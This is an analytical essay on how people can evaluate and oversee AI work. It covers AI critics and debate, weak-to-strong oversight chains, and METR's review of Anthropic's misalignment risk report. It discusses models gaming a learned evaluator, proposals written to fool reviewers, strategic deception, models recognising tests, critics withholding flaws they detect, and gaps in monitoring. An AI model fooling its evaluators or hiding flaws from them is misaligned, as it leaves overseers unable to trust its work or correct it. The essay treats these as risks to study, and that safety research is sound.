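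Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on an evaluator because the model being trained changes in response to the scores. In one training run, the evaluator's scores climbed while the model's real performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept retraining the evaluator on real test results for a small share of the model's work, real performance ended up six times as high as when the evaluator stayed fixed. Retraining it on a language model's judgments helped less.

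Choosing the right work to audit can reduce the amount of auditing such corrections need. In the experiments with short programs, 150 test results for programs the evaluator had picked improved it slightly more than 1,500 results for random programs, because its mistakes do the most harm among the programs it scores highest. On real code, where the evaluator was very weak, this advantage disappeared. Merely rescaling scores doesn't help with selection, because if a judge marks everything too low, raising all its scores leaves the same attempt on top.

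### The dispute over checking and making

Evaluators will face more of these problems if producers surpass them in ability. Researchers have debated this mainly for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because some of them hope to hand much of that work to AI. That would be safe only if somebody could tell good alignment research from bad.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Spectators can see who is winning a game they couldn't play themselves, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write but only about 12 to review.

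Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of them, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right, because both committees may have missed the same flaw.

Leike acknowledges exceptions. Without laboratory equipment, buyers can't tell whether a dietary supplement works, and many supplements on sale are poor. In another of his examples, someone who controls the random numbers in an AI training run can use them to plant a hidden weakness in the model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would approve the training code.

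Two other alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, debated the idea in the discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Wentworth objected that training an AI to write proposals that look good to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. He argued that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents a reviewer would approve are correct, because correctness is an extra and demanding condition. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, an AI that wrote a promising one at random would practically never write one that works.

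Christiano replied that, by the same count, human researchers would look unreliable, since most of the documents that could persuade their colleagues are wrong too. People do better than the count implies because they don't write persuasive documents at random. Wentworth answered that people can inspect their own reasoning and show it to others. An AI that thinks very differently from people might find it easier to invent a line of reasoning they can follow than to actually reason that way.

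They also disagreed about what makes a subject easy to evaluate. Wentworth thought that mathematicians and physicists can judge work well where they have precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment researchers didn't yet have such definitions. Christiano placed alignment between the easy and hard subjects, and argued that people can recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one. He accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but expected the reverse if the review is long and the critics are well informed.

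Leike separated two versions of the claim. The strong version, which he thought was probably false, is that people without help would never accept a bad proposal. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than people with the same assistance can write them. He worried much more about accepting bad proposals than about rejecting good ones, because a developer who rejects a good proposal can generate more.

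Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argued that the person who delegates is often the weak point. He believes that most of the goods in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because he doesn't know to look for them when he buys. AI systems doing alignment work would likewise leave flaws where nobody thinks to look.

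One reply was that this shows only that checking is hard, while the disputed claim is that checking is easier than making. A buyer who can't find every fault in a refrigerator still gets a much better one than they could build. Several people also thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who in their view doesn't believe checking is generally easy.

Wentworth responded that if people need an AI system to have some property in order to survive, and nobody can verify that property, then it doesn't matter how many other properties are easy to check. His examples include whether the system is strategically deceiving people. A critic answered that developers could study the simpler kinds of deception they do detect, and stop producing such systems until they understood the harder kinds.

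Leike and Christiano's argument can therefore hold even if evaluators miss some bad work, as long as evaluators with AI help catch enough of it to improve the next round and no miss is so serious that there is no next round. Wentworth's argument requires that at least one essential property remain uncheckable even with help, and that training produce systems that lack it. Knowing how hard checking is relative to making isn't enough to decide between the two arguments, because checking could be ten times easier than making and still be too hard for anyone to do.

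A critic in the 2022 discussion says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent pessimist, has a different reason. On this account, he expects any AI capable enough to help with alignment to be trying to kill people already. If that is right, better evaluation of research proposals would come too late.

### Familiar and unfamiliar knowledge

Experiments on factual knowledge suggest that the advantage of checking answers over producing them depends on how familiar the subject is. *The Future of Facts* trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers.

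Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. They could recall and verify facts that many people have written about, such as recent share prices. When fewer people had written about a fact, the models could often verify it even if they couldn't recall it, and when very few had, they could do neither. Old lottery results were the hardest facts for them.

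Checking an answer was easier than producing one only when the model was partly familiar with the subject. A model that knows a subject well can do both, and one that has barely encountered it has no advantage as a checker. The experiments tested memory for single facts, not reasoning, so they provide little evidence about evaluating proofs or research plans. But if reasoning follows the same pattern, evaluators will lose their advantage on highly novel work.

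When researchers retrained the models to give a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model judge in a fast-moving field might approve outdated work for the same reason.

### AI critics and debates

A critic is a model that points out possible flaws in another model's work, so a person only has to decide whether each one is real. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that it is much easier to judge whether a reported bug is genuine than to find it in a large code base. He had earlier cited a 2022 OpenAI experiment in which people with a critic's help found 50% more flaws than people without it. The critic helped even though it was no better than people at the task and the task wasn't hard. Leike suggested that the people may not have been very careful, or that even weak models are good at noticing flaws.

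A 50% improvement can still leave most flaws undetected, since someone who would find 30% alone would find 45% with help. Critics also raise false alarms, so a person who can't judge their objections gains little from receiving more of them. When AI systems reviewed machine-learning papers, most of their mathematical objections were wrong.

A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it could recognise if asked. OpenAI tested for this by comparing the flaws a model could detect with those it described. Leike reports that the gap was surprisingly small but didn't shrink as models grew larger. That result is old, and current models are far more capable and have had much more training on people's approval.

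In debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge chooses between them. The judge doesn't have to check everything if each debater points out the other's worst mistake. This depends on false claims being easier to refute than to defend.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment tested this only partially. Reading arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve people's overall accuracy, but neither argument included a rebuttal pointing out the other's mistakes.

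Even a real exchange could fail in at least two ways. A false argument might be so long that the honest debater can't find the faulty step and can only insist that one exists. Or the debaters might share a false belief, particularly if they are copies of one model, so neither challenges it.

How developers train the models may matter as much as the format. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model trained to convince a weaker verifier produced reasoning that people found easier to check. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on predicted approval made errors harder for people to catch. The results may differ because Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier along with the model, so the verifier could learn from its mistakes. The evaluator that researchers kept retraining on real test results also held up much better than the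 fixed one.

### Smaller parts and checkable forms

Another remedy is to divide a large judgment into small ones. Christiano's theoretical model HCH takes this to its limit. A person does a little of the work and passes subquestions to AI systems, which divide them further until they can answer each one immediately.

Splitting work into parts works best for finding flaws within a single part. For example, splitting research proofs into modules helped Barkallah and colleagues find slightly more errors. It works less well for flaws between parts, such as those in the connection between the 737 MAX's trim software and its sensors.

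Some work can't be divided in a way that shows who made a mistake. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs properly. If the product fails, a worker who made one connector may never learn whether that connector was the cause, because tracing the failure would be a large project in itself.

Dividing work also increases false alarms. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject an argument, a sound argument with 100 steps will pass only 37% of the time. A more lenient evaluator would reject fewer sound arguments but miss more flaws.

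Developers can also require work in a form that is easy to check. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. An evaluator can get around this by accepting only programs that obviously stop. It will avoid misses, but it will raise false alarms by rejecting some good programs that are too hard to follow. This trade suits Leike's approach because he thinks developers can make up for false alarms by generating more work.

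Formal proof is the strictest form of this, but many questions don't fit it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* points out that nobody knows how to express the claim that a drug target is promising in a form a proof checker could verify. The paper proposes that models instead express their reasoning as predictions with probabilities, which can later be checked against real outcomes. In its small experiments with programs, this didn't encourage vague predictions. But a program produces its result almost immediately, while a drug trial takes years. Requiring strict forms may also exclude good ideas that nobody can yet state precisely.

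These remedies will therefore work better for some tasks than for others, even within a single field. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith says that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) similarly distinguishes between checks in university mathematics that are easy but limited and checks that take nearly as much competence as doing the work. Osano proposes that students delegate to AI only as much as they can verify independently. A developer who followed the same rule would automate the easily checked research first and delay automating the rest.

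### Overseeing models stronger than the overseer

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers caught far fewer errors when the producer was stronger, so a wider gap in ability between producer and evaluator should make oversight harder. The Python experiment didn't test a judge weaker than the producer, which is the case that matters most for overseeing future systems, so it doesn't show how much harder oversight would become.

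One proposal is to keep each capability gap small by having people oversee a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use that model to help oversee a stronger one, and so on. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post defended this by imagining that people have AI systems twice as smart as they are and need to align systems four times as smart. The participant argued that if the first systems are aligned, people are better off using them, and if they aren't, people have already failed and doing the remaining research by hand is unlikely to change much.

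The argument leaves out a third possibility, that people discover the first systems are misaligned and stop. Whether they can do so depends on how well they evaluate those systems, so the whole chain depends on that first evaluation. Errors can also accumulate along the chain. If each of five stages independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 59%.

There may also be too few people to do the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it still depends on human time. Companies then have an incentive to release unchecked work, since they collect the profit while other people bear much of the risk. Using AI to check AI would save time, but Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots would give companies false confidence.

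They also expect the supply of skilled evaluators to shrink, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to judge. Osano has the same concern about students, who may never learn to criticise a proof if they have never had to construct one. Teachers successfully responded to similar fears about calculators by emphasising number sense more. But a calculator is reliable at what it does and can't write a proof, whereas a language model can attempt almost anything in the course and make convincing mistakes. Both papers are theoretical, so they establish only that this could happen.

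### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also have to judge whether a whole model is safe to use, with no known correct answer to check their judgment against. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

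Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts to make such a judgment. Its argument about misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that the developer didn't intend, consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic doesn't know about.

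Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, its tests of the current ones, and its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, which are somewhat like planting errors to see whether reviewers find them. The report lists several ways the conclusion could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

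METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that its methods would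 detect a higher risk if there were one.

That last doubt is about the detection rate, which affects how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests never fail a safe model. If the tests would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, passing them lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If they would catch it 20% of the time, passing lowers the chance only to about 8%.

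Assurances that depend on models having limited capabilities also weaken as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of the same report, this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.
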